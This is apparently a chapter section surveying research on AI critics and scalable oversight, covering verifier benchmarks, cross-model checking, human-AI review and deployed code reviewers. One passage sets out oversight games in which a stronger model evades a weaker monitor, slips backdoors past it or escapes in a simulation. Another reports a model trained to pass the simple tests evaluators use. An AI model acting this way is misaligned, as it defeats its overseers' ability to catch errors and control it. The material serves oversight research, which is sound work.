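A task can be hard for a critic because the generator is more capable than the critic, because nobody has a reference answer, or because the work is too long to read closely. CriticGPT gave people no significant help with competition code, but the experiment couldn't show which of these difficulties was the cause. Later, narrower studies come closer to isolating each one.

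### Training on easy problems and judging hard ones

If people can label only easy problems, a critic has to judge solutions to harder problems than any it learned from. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, which sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. They trained generators and reward models on levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as if nobody had solutions to them. The main reward model learned from PRM800K's step labels and from final answers.

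Weighted voting with this reward model beat majority voting, and its lead was larger on the hard levels. With 1,024 solutions per problem from a 34-billion-parameter generator, weighted voting solved 52.5% of MATH500. Majority voting among 256 solutions from generators of the same size, also trained on easy problems, solved at most 46.0%.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels still improved the choice among solutions from a 34-billion-parameter generator. Math-Shepherd's 7-billion-parameter process reward model had done worse than majority voting at choosing among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter generator. The narrower size gap may explain part of the difference. The human labels may also explain part of it, since Math-Shepherd used rollout labels, which are unreliable on hard problems.

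The results were less impressive when Sun and colleagues used a PRM's scores to train a 7-billion-parameter generator on problems of every level. Nearly all of the improvement came from easy problems. The generator's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on the easy levels, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on the hard ones, or about three more of the 262 hard problems. Its overall score was 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model whose training had covered all five levels.

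Training on easier problems also worked to some extent for programming. An outcome reward model (ORM) trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs that a 34-billion-parameter model wrote for each harder problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved from zero to three out of 100.

These results show that a reward model can be useful on problems somewhat harder than those in its training data. But the hard problems were the same kind as the easy ones, and the study measured which answers the reward models chose, not whether they found the wrong steps.

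### Checking by a model from another family

A checker might not need to be stronger than the generator if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model read another's answer without writing anything. They measured how improbable the checker found each token:

surprise = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ) ÷ T)

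where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p₁ is the probability that the checker gave to the first one. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. If both have a probability of 0.9, it is 1.1. In one example, a Llama model wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model of similar size assigns that token a low probability.

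The researchers scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the checker's surprise scored 0.73 on average and the generator's own uncertainty scored 0.60. The checker's score barely correlated with how much more accurate it was than the generator, and some of the best results came from pairing models of the same size from different families.

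Ability mattered more on TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions in their own words. Pairs with a large difference in accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small one. When a Qwen model checked a Mistral model that was almost equally accurate, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing. A checker that lacks the same knowledge as the generator has no basis for flagging its mistake. On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the average was only 0.62, and ability had no clear effect.

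Gorbett and Jana conclude that a similar-sized model from another family is enough to check answers to questions like MMLU's. But in their best same-size example, the checker was the more accurate model, answering 72% of MMLU questions correctly compared with the generator's 56%. They tested no checker that was less accurate than the generator, so the study doesn't show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The method also measures doubt but doesn't provide the explanation a person would need.

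### Estimating the odds of successful oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight changes as the difference in ability grows. They model it as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini that tries to escape its oversight. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard's probability of winning is

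p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini in that game. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

The researchers distinguish a model's skill at a game from its general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assume that game skill is flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when more ability no longer helps. For example, suppose the game rating starts at 800 and rises by half a point for each point of general rating between 1,000 and 1,400. A model with a general rating of 1,200 then has a game rating of 900, and every model above 1,400 has a game rating of 1,000. Models playing a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern, and their skill levelled off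 once they found the winning strategy.

The researchers then fitted lines to four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
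| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Guards improve, Houdinis stay mostly level | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, so debate's estimate of 51.7% is hardly better than no oversight, even though debate looks much safer than the other methods.

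These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of game skill, and the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage over equally able Houdinis.

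| Steps | Chance per step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |

Two steps work best here. With more steps, each opponent is easier to beat, but there are more chances to fail. If the game favours Houdinis at equal ability, a single step appears to be best, and its chance of success is low.

Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the closest to a critic's job. The Houdini has to insert a flaw that the program's tests don't catch, that produces a wrong output on an input the Houdini chooses, and that the Guard doesn't notice. More able Houdinis won more often, but mainly because their backdoors were more likely to work. Among backdoors that worked, those written by more able models were no more likely to escape notice, so the game is poor evidence that critics fall behind at finding errors.

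Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate appears to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested. The calculation assumes that game skill never levels off and that the steps of nested oversight are independent. The Houdinis were also prompted to play their role. The formulas are useful for reasoning about oversight, but the percentages are not reliable forecasts.

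### Marking olympiad proofs step by step

Finding errors is harder without a reference answer, even for a critic as able as the generator. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test this, using 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions and solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. More than three quarters of the solutions are to open-ended problems, such as proofs. A step that relies on an earlier claim gets no credit unless the solution has justified the claim and applied it properly. The human markers could consult the official solutions.

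The table shows how well some of the 29 tested critics judged each step, judged whole solutions and located the first error. As on ProcessBench, each score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and incorrect cases.

| Critic | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
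| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen's PRM, 72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Qwen's PRM had scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, so its performance fell by more than half. Weak critics failed mainly by approving nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues also report ordinary averages of the two accuracies, and the two kinds of average together imply that Llama accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only 10% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 94% and 79%, which suggests the best critic missed about a fifth of the wrong steps.

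GPT-5 also wrote some of the solutions, which may have affected how well it judged them. The later GPT-5.4 scored no higher on this benchmark. One possible reason is that some of the remaining disagreements come from mistakes or borderline decisions by the human markers, despite three rounds of review.

### Training a second model to check the critiques

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to judge proofs without reference solutions and then used it to train a generator. The training loop worked as follows:

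1. **Mark proofs.** The team collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, and a DeepSeek model wrote and revised solutions. Mathematicians gave a sample of them 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamental flaw.
2. **Train the critic.** The critic lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts', provided it follows the required format.
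3. **Mark critiques.** Mathematicians also scored the critic's analyses, judging whether the problems it reported were real and justified its score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these marks.
4. **Retrain the critic.** Its reward is now the reward from step 2 multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark.
5. **Train the generator.** The generator writes a proof and an assessment of it, and the critic and meta-verifier supply the reward.
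6. **Label new proofs.** The improved generator's proofs become training data for the critic, and the loop repeats.

The meta-verifier addresses the problem of rewarding critics only for the right verdict. In step 4, a critique that scores a flawed proof correctly but reports a nonexistent error gets no reward if the meta-verifier gives it 0. With this change, the average mark for the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But these marks came from the same meta-verifier that was used for the training reward, so they don't show how many false claims a mathematician would still have found.

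The generator needed a similar incentive. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the critic easily found flaws. The team therefore used this reward:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × mark for self-assessment

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its difference from the critic's score. If the meta-verifier gives every self-assessment full marks, the rewards are as follows.

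| Critic's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting an error therefore pays better than denying it, and correcting it before submitting pays best.

To label new proofs automatically, the critic analyses each one several times. The meta-verifier then checks each analysis that reports a problem several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of those checks confirm it. The proof is labelled with the lowest score it received if enough of the analyses that gave that score are valid. If no reported problem is confirmed, the label is 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

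Analyzing a proof repeatedly helps catch errors that the critic detects only occasionally. But if the critic never detects an error, the proof gets full marks, and training on that label would teach the critic to keep accepting the error.

Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. The loop still depends on human grading. Experts wrote or checked the earlier labels for proofs and supplied the original marks for critiques, which they could do because they could follow the proofs.

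For the contest results, the generator started with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then used these analyses to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64. Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

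Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is good evidence that a trained critic can judge difficult proofs without a reference answer, although it comes from only 24 problems. The generator also scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in another comparison, but this is much weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own critic did the grading, and only DeepSeek's generator had trained on that critic's scores.

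Research mathematics would be a harder test of the method. A competition problem has a proof that a strong student can find in hours, but a new conjecture may be false, and few people may be qualified to grade the proofs and critiques needed for training.

### Locating errors in long agent runs

An agent is a model that works through many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. The record of these steps can be too long for a person to read closely. Zhang and colleagues tested how often different methods find the earliest error in records from simulated household tasks, online shopping and research questions.

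| Method | Earliest error found |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, brute-force search | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1, binary search | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1, direct question | 28.0% |
| AgentDebug, using GPT-4.1 | 45.0% |
| GPRM, 14B | 54.0% |

Asking GPT-4.1 directly worked better than either search, perhaps because a search involves many judgements and one mistake can lead it to the wrong step. GPRM did best even though it was trained on mathematics, but it still missed nearly half of the errors. Naming both the step and the part of the agent that failed was harder, and GPRM did both correctly in 39.0% of cases. The comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, so stronger general models might do better. The earliest error is not always the decisive one, because an agent can recover from a mistake and fail later for another reason.

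Comparing several runs can reveal errors without anyone having to spot them in a single record. *ExComm* (2026) describes a system in which agents work on the same problem in parallel, each keeping a list of its beliefs. After each stage, a separate module looks for contradictions between the lists and uses tools to work out which claim is right. It sends the result only to the agents involved. They add it to their lists but keep their original beliefs in case the correction is wrong.

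In runs by four Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents, about 70% of the errors contradicted another agent's belief. Other agents shared only 5.6% of the errors in competition mathematics and 13.6% of those in research questions. In the remaining cases, the other agents had no relevant belief. These figures could understate how often agents agree on a mistake, because other models identified and sorted the errors and may have missed some that they shared with the agents.

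The system averaged 46.2% accuracy on five sets of problems, compared with 40.5% for the best alternative using the same model. With Qwen3.5-4B, it raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3%. These gains suggest that looking for contradictions is a practical way to find errors in long runs, provided there is enough computation to run several agents.

### Reading the same work many times

Another way to find more errors is to have a critic read the same work repeatedly. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how far this helps. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and a function counted as defective if it passed the tests the model had seen but failed hidden ones. A critic model from another company then read 110 defective functions and 150 correct ones without seeing the hidden tests. A function counted as flagged if, in any reading, the critic reported a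 problem serious enough to block it.

The study also used SciCode, a set of research programming problems divided into steps, with tests written by scientists. The table shows the results for both kinds of code.

| Code | Auditor | Readings | Defective flagged | Correct flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
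| General | Three model families | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Scientific, given the whole problem | GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Scientific, given one step | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% |
| Scientific, given one step | GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |

On general code, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the defective functions in a single reading and about 30% in eight readings combined. If each reading had the same independent chance of flagging any defect, eight would have flagged 60%, so the readings mostly flagged the same defects. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, so the study did not find a ceiling on what repeated readings can flag.

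More readings also produced more false alarms. The generator wrote 910 correct functions and 110 defective ones. With that mix, at the rates for eight readings, only 18% of the auditor's flags would be on defective code. Twenty readings by three families would flag more of the defective functions, but only 14% of the flags would be on defective code.

An auditor with low recall can still report problems in the defective functions it doesn't block. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked far fewer defective functions than GPT-5.6 Terra did. But when Dong counted every reported problem, however minor, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the defective functions and Terra 34.5%. Sonnet also flagged more of the correct functions under this rule.

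The three model families never flagged 57 of the defective functions. Two model raters judged that the instructions for 44 of these didn't make clear what the hidden tests required, so a person might not have found those defects either. All such ratings in the study came from models, including one that had helped to run it, so people still need to check this explanation for the misses.

The instructions also affected the results for scientific code. When the auditor received the whole problem, it sometimes flagged a correct step for not solving all of it. Presenting the single step as the task nearly halved the false alarms but also lowered recall.

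The functions were short, so these results don't directly show how critics cope with long work. A separate test on tables of scientific data comes closer. The auditor noticed many mixed-up units and swapped columns, but it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled, which are faults that require comparing many rows. A program written from the tables' documentation caught 92 of the 140 faults, compared with the auditor's 65. Together they caught 112, with false alarms on four of 140 clean tables.

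Errors appear even harder to find in whole research papers. Dong cites a 2025 benchmark of serious errors in scientific manuscripts, on which no model exceeded 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision. Those results predate the strongest current models.

### Whether checking was easier than solving

The case for critics rests on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In Hard2Verify, only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct. When the model judged whole solutions as a critic, its accuracies on correct and flawed ones averaged 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could often tell that a solution was wrong even though it rarely wrote a correct one. It scored much lower at naming the first error, which suggests that checking had a smaller advantage over solving on that task.

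On grade-school mathematics, solving the problem again was the best check. When Gorbett and Jana had the checker write its own solution and compared the two answers, disagreement scored 0.90 as a sign of error. Having the checker read the generator's answer without writing anything scored 0.62, and asking it whether the answer was correct scored 0.60. On MMLU, solving and reading were almost equally good. Reading takes much less computation, but here it was less accurate when the answer required several steps of reasoning. The comparison didn't include a checker that reasoned about the solution before judging it.

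In the study of short programs, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote correct code 84% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Terra blocked only a tenth of the defective functions in one reading. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the defective functions had already passed the visible tests and many of the instructions were unclear. Still, the study shows that a generator's mistakes can be hard to find even on tasks where most attempts succeed.

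Rather than rely on checking being easier by nature, the DeepSeek team used more computation for it as the generator improved, so that the critic could label proofs it might misjudge if it checked them only once. In the contest runs, checking just the first 64 proofs of each problem took 4,096 analyses.

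## Critics beside human reviewers and in deployed code review

A critic's findings are useful only if they help the person or model reading them judge the work more accurately. People working without a critic have plenty of room for improvement. In the RLHF experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators earned more for correct judgements, but even before the model's RLHF training they misjudged 31.3% of the programs and over 40% of the answers about stories, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. After the training, they misjudged 45.7% of the programs and 48.2% or 58.5% of the story answers, depending on the reward model.

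The faults in the training code cast doubt on the increase. But people did make these mistakes, regardless of how the answers were produced, so the figures still show how unreliable a judgement made in a few minutes can be.

Evaluators usually checked the programs with a few simple tests. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test, while some from after it passed all three to five that the evaluator wrote. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, so it had in effect practised passing the kind of check that people use. Its wrong programs were also harder to read after the training. A critic that traced the code on unusual inputs might have helped, but the study didn't test any form of assistance.

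### People and an AI checker together

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared how well people, an AI checker and combinations of the two judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. The checker searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, used the most common verdict, and took the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the checker's confidence.

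| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| Checker, with people judging the sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations shown to the people | 91.3% |

People took over the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The checker was right about 60.5% of these and people about 71.3%, so the net gain was

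280 × (0.713 − 0.605) = 30 sentences

or 1.6% of the total. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off for its high accuracy on these same sentences, which probably flatters the result slightly, though a range of other cut-offs also beat the checker alone.

The researchers also tried ten ways of showing people the checker's output. When people saw its verdicts, explanations and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as people improved with practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made people less accurate.

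This is awkward for critics because a written critique usually argues for a verdict. It might be safer for a critic to point to a step and show the relevant source or calculation without saying the step is wrong. The study covered only fact-checking, so it is unclear whether this would work for code or mathematics.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found less benefit from assistance. They told people that a model was usually but not always right, then had them judge its answers to difficult questions. In the first experiment, with 192 participants, GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Everyone could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, people researched the model's answers online, some with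 a research guide the model had written. With or without the guide, people became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people and a model together outperformed either alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy helps only while people know things that the model doesn't. Their explanation also fits a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which they cite. In that review, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better judge, and better than either alone when people were the better judges.

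*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a more favourable result. People judged a small Qwen model's answers to maths questions from China's university entrance exam. The model answered 46.1% correctly, more than people did when they solved the problems themselves. People who judged its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who judged its critiques of those answers did only about three points better, at 56.3%. So people could supervise a model that solved these problems better than they did, but they were still wrong almost half the time.

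Reviewers who read the same critique may also make the same mistake. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people with the same AI critique rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have pulled the four ratings together, which would make their agreement look more meaningful than it was. The trial involved only four people and one paper, so it illustrates this risk but doesn't establish it.

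### Critiques that a model has to follow

The reader of a critique can also be a model that uses it to revise its work. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, had people write critiques of video captions, some of which ran to 400 words. They used the following workflow:

1. People label details that are easy to miss, such as camera shake.
2. A model drafts a caption from the labels.
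3. An expert writes a critique of what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the caption by following the critique.
5. The expert revises the critique until the new caption is accurate.

The last step gives experts a practical reason to write accurate, complete and constructive critiques, because flaws in a critique show up in the caption. A false claim adds a new mistake, and an overlooked mistake stays there. If the critique says only that a man isn't wearing white, the model has to guess the colour. A second reviewer checks both the critique and the caption. Experts earn bonuses for work without errors, and reviewers earn them for valid corrections.

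The researchers used the drafts, critiques and final captions to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write captions, choose the better of two captions, and write critiques. To find out which qualities of a critique mattered, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the critiques in one way at a time, by replacing true points with false ones, deleting necessary corrections, or removing the suggested fix.

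| Critiques used for training | Caption score | Better caption chosen | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, after the second review | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Expert, before the second review | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Corrections deleted | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False points added | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

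Every kind of damage weakened all three abilities. False points did the most harm, leaving the model slightly worse than chance at choosing the better caption. The ranking of the three kinds of damage is less certain than the finding that each one matters, because the ranking may depend on how much Gemini changed in each case.

The caption and critique scores measure overlap in wording with reference texts from the same workflow. This disadvantages Gemini's critiques, since a good critique in a different style scores poorly. The damaged critiques are less affected because they started as the experts' own. The researchers had accepted only the top 3% of more than 600 applicants and trained them for a month, yet the second review still made a large difference, so careful selection alone wasn't enough to produce good critiques.

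### Longer work traces and more false alarms

Some organisations have one model approve or reject another's work. The overseer often receives a trace, which is the first model's own account of its steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem was overseers rejecting correct work, rather than confident traces persuading them to accept mistakes.

The researchers gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. Each task had a correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement, and the customer reviews shown to the overseer always contained the evidence against the wrong one. The researchers varied only whether each review included its restaurant's name and the trace, which ranged from none to a long one stating that the broken requirement had been checked.

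The overseers rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no trace and all of them when they saw the longest traces. In 98% of these cases, they correctly named the broken requirement. But when the reviews lacked restaurant names, they also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with a detailed one. Three of the models accounted for most of that increase.

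| Share of correct recommendations rejected | No names, no trace | No names, longest trace | Names, no trace | Names, longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without names.

Restaurant names helped because, without them, the overseer's stated reason for about 60% of false alarms was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared when names were included, but longer traces still increased false alarms in the three susceptible models. In many of the remaining rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. Qwen's confidence scores didn't help identify its errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation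 and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues describe the change with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

H is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects, F is the share of correct ones it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on a normal curve (0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%). A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, and a lower c means it rejects more readily. When overseers had a detailed trace instead of none, d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The researchers conclude that the overseers became more suspicious but no less able. The fall in c is convincing, but the d′ figures are less so because, when H is close to 100%, they depend heavily on how the researchers adjust for having so few misses.

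The cost can be considerable. Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the overseers would miss seven wrong ones without a trace and none with a detailed one. They would also reject 300 correct ones instead of 195. That is 105 extra false alarms for seven extra catches, which is worthwhile only if a missed error costs at least 15 times as much as a false alarm. If only a tenth of the recommendations were wrong, the threshold would be

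(900 × 0.21) ÷ (100 × 0.014) = 135 times

The experiment doesn't show whether a trace can hide an error when the evidence is incomplete or hard to find, which is when a critic would be most needed. It also covers only one kind of task.

### Why OpenAI's code reviewer favours precision

McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which balance of precision and recall was best for CriticGPT. The developers of OpenAI's later code reviewer, which is part of its coding agent Codex, had to choose one. In a written account from December 2025, Trębacz explains that they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, since people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. The reviewer should make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

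P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. If the comment has an 80% chance of being right, it saves 48 − 10 − 4 = 34 minutes on average. At 30%, it saves 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should not make it. A comment about a spelling mistake that would take five minutes to fix later isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer than that.

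Trębacz considers extra false alarms acceptable when a critic supplies rewards for training a generator, because nobody has to read its comments. However, the generator may learn to write overly cautious code to avoid false alarms. OpenAI therefore treats training a critic to supply rewards and training one for human readers as separate tasks.

An OpenAI customer story supports the concern about noise. It reports that engineers at the software company Datadog ignored earlier AI review tools because the suggestions were too shallow or too noisy, but found many of Codex's comments worth reading. Because OpenAI sells Codex, the complaint about older tools is more informative than the praise. Developers also care about speed. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review at the internet company was often hours, and that human reviewers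 then left a handful of nitpicks about variable names.

Checking a comment can take much longer than 10 minutes. In the talk on the reviewer, Trębacz described rejecting comments at first and learning only after an hour's work that Codex was right. Even experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments struggled to tell which were correct when the code wasn't their own. This weakens the hope that a reader can confirm a bug in seconds once a critic points it out, as was possible with the "/safedir" program.

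### What adoption figures leave out

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

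These figures are good evidence that developers find many of the comments useful, but they don't measure precision directly. An author may ignore a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did, or make an unnecessary change because the comment sounds convincing. The lower figure for Codex's own code could mean that the reviewer is worse at checking it, or that people take less care over code they didn't write. Trębacz considers the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. But the reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same bugs, and we can't tell from a comment rate how often that happens.

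OpenAI also measured how many known bugs the reviewer found with different amounts of computation. The reviewer found many of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation the generator had used, though its performance fell faster on Codex's code as computation was reduced. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it can't measure how many others the reviewer missed.

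The same difficulty affects OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a report from a developer of coding agents on its own review bot. A language model lists the suggestions on each pull request and decides which of them the final code reflects. The bot's precision is the share of its suggestions that pull request authors adopted, and its recall is the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. If authors adopt eight bug fixes and the bot suggested six of them, its recall is 75%. But if the code also contains 12 bugs that nobody noticed, the bot found only 6 of 20 bugs, or 30%.

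OpenHands also counts precision as perfect when the bot makes no suggestions. If the bot made none on half of the pull requests, and authors adopted 40% of its suggestions on each of the others, its average precision would be 70%. The company reports that the average time to merge a change has fallen by 58% since it introduced the bot. This is a benefit if the code is as good as before, but reviews may also be faster because they are less careful.

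A better test would be how often accepted code later needs a repair, because that count includes bugs that every reviewer missed. Trębacz reports fewer such repairs at OpenAI but gives no figures. People there have begun to treat a clean review as a sign that code is safe. This makes missed bugs more harmful, because human reviewers may look less carefully.

Isotopes AI, which sells a system for financial analysis, reports that critics for code and charts caught 87.8% of errors before users saw them (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026, *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*). The paper covers 522 sessions and counts an error in each of the 392 that didn't pass the critics the first time. In 344 of these, the system revised its work until the critics and the user accepted it. A final critic rescued seven more sessions, and users rejected the other 41.

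An "error" here is mostly whatever a critic objected to. If a critic rejects correct work and later accepts another version, the session counts as a successful catch. Suppose half of the 344 catches were false alarms. The rate would fall to

172 ÷ (172 + 48) = 78%

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms, so the 87.8% is one company's account of how often its system reached an accepted result after a critic intervened. That figure would be 64% if users had also failed to notice errors in another 50 sessions. Repeated attempts used 38.6% of the credits charged for the sessions that needed them.

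Their comparison on a task with a known answer is more informative, though small. The system had to find a $40 discrepancy between a set of invoices and an expense report. It succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with critics, while a single model without them succeeded in 6 of 10. Asking the single model to check its own work made its results worse. In three of five trials that had started with the right answer, it switched to a wrong one.
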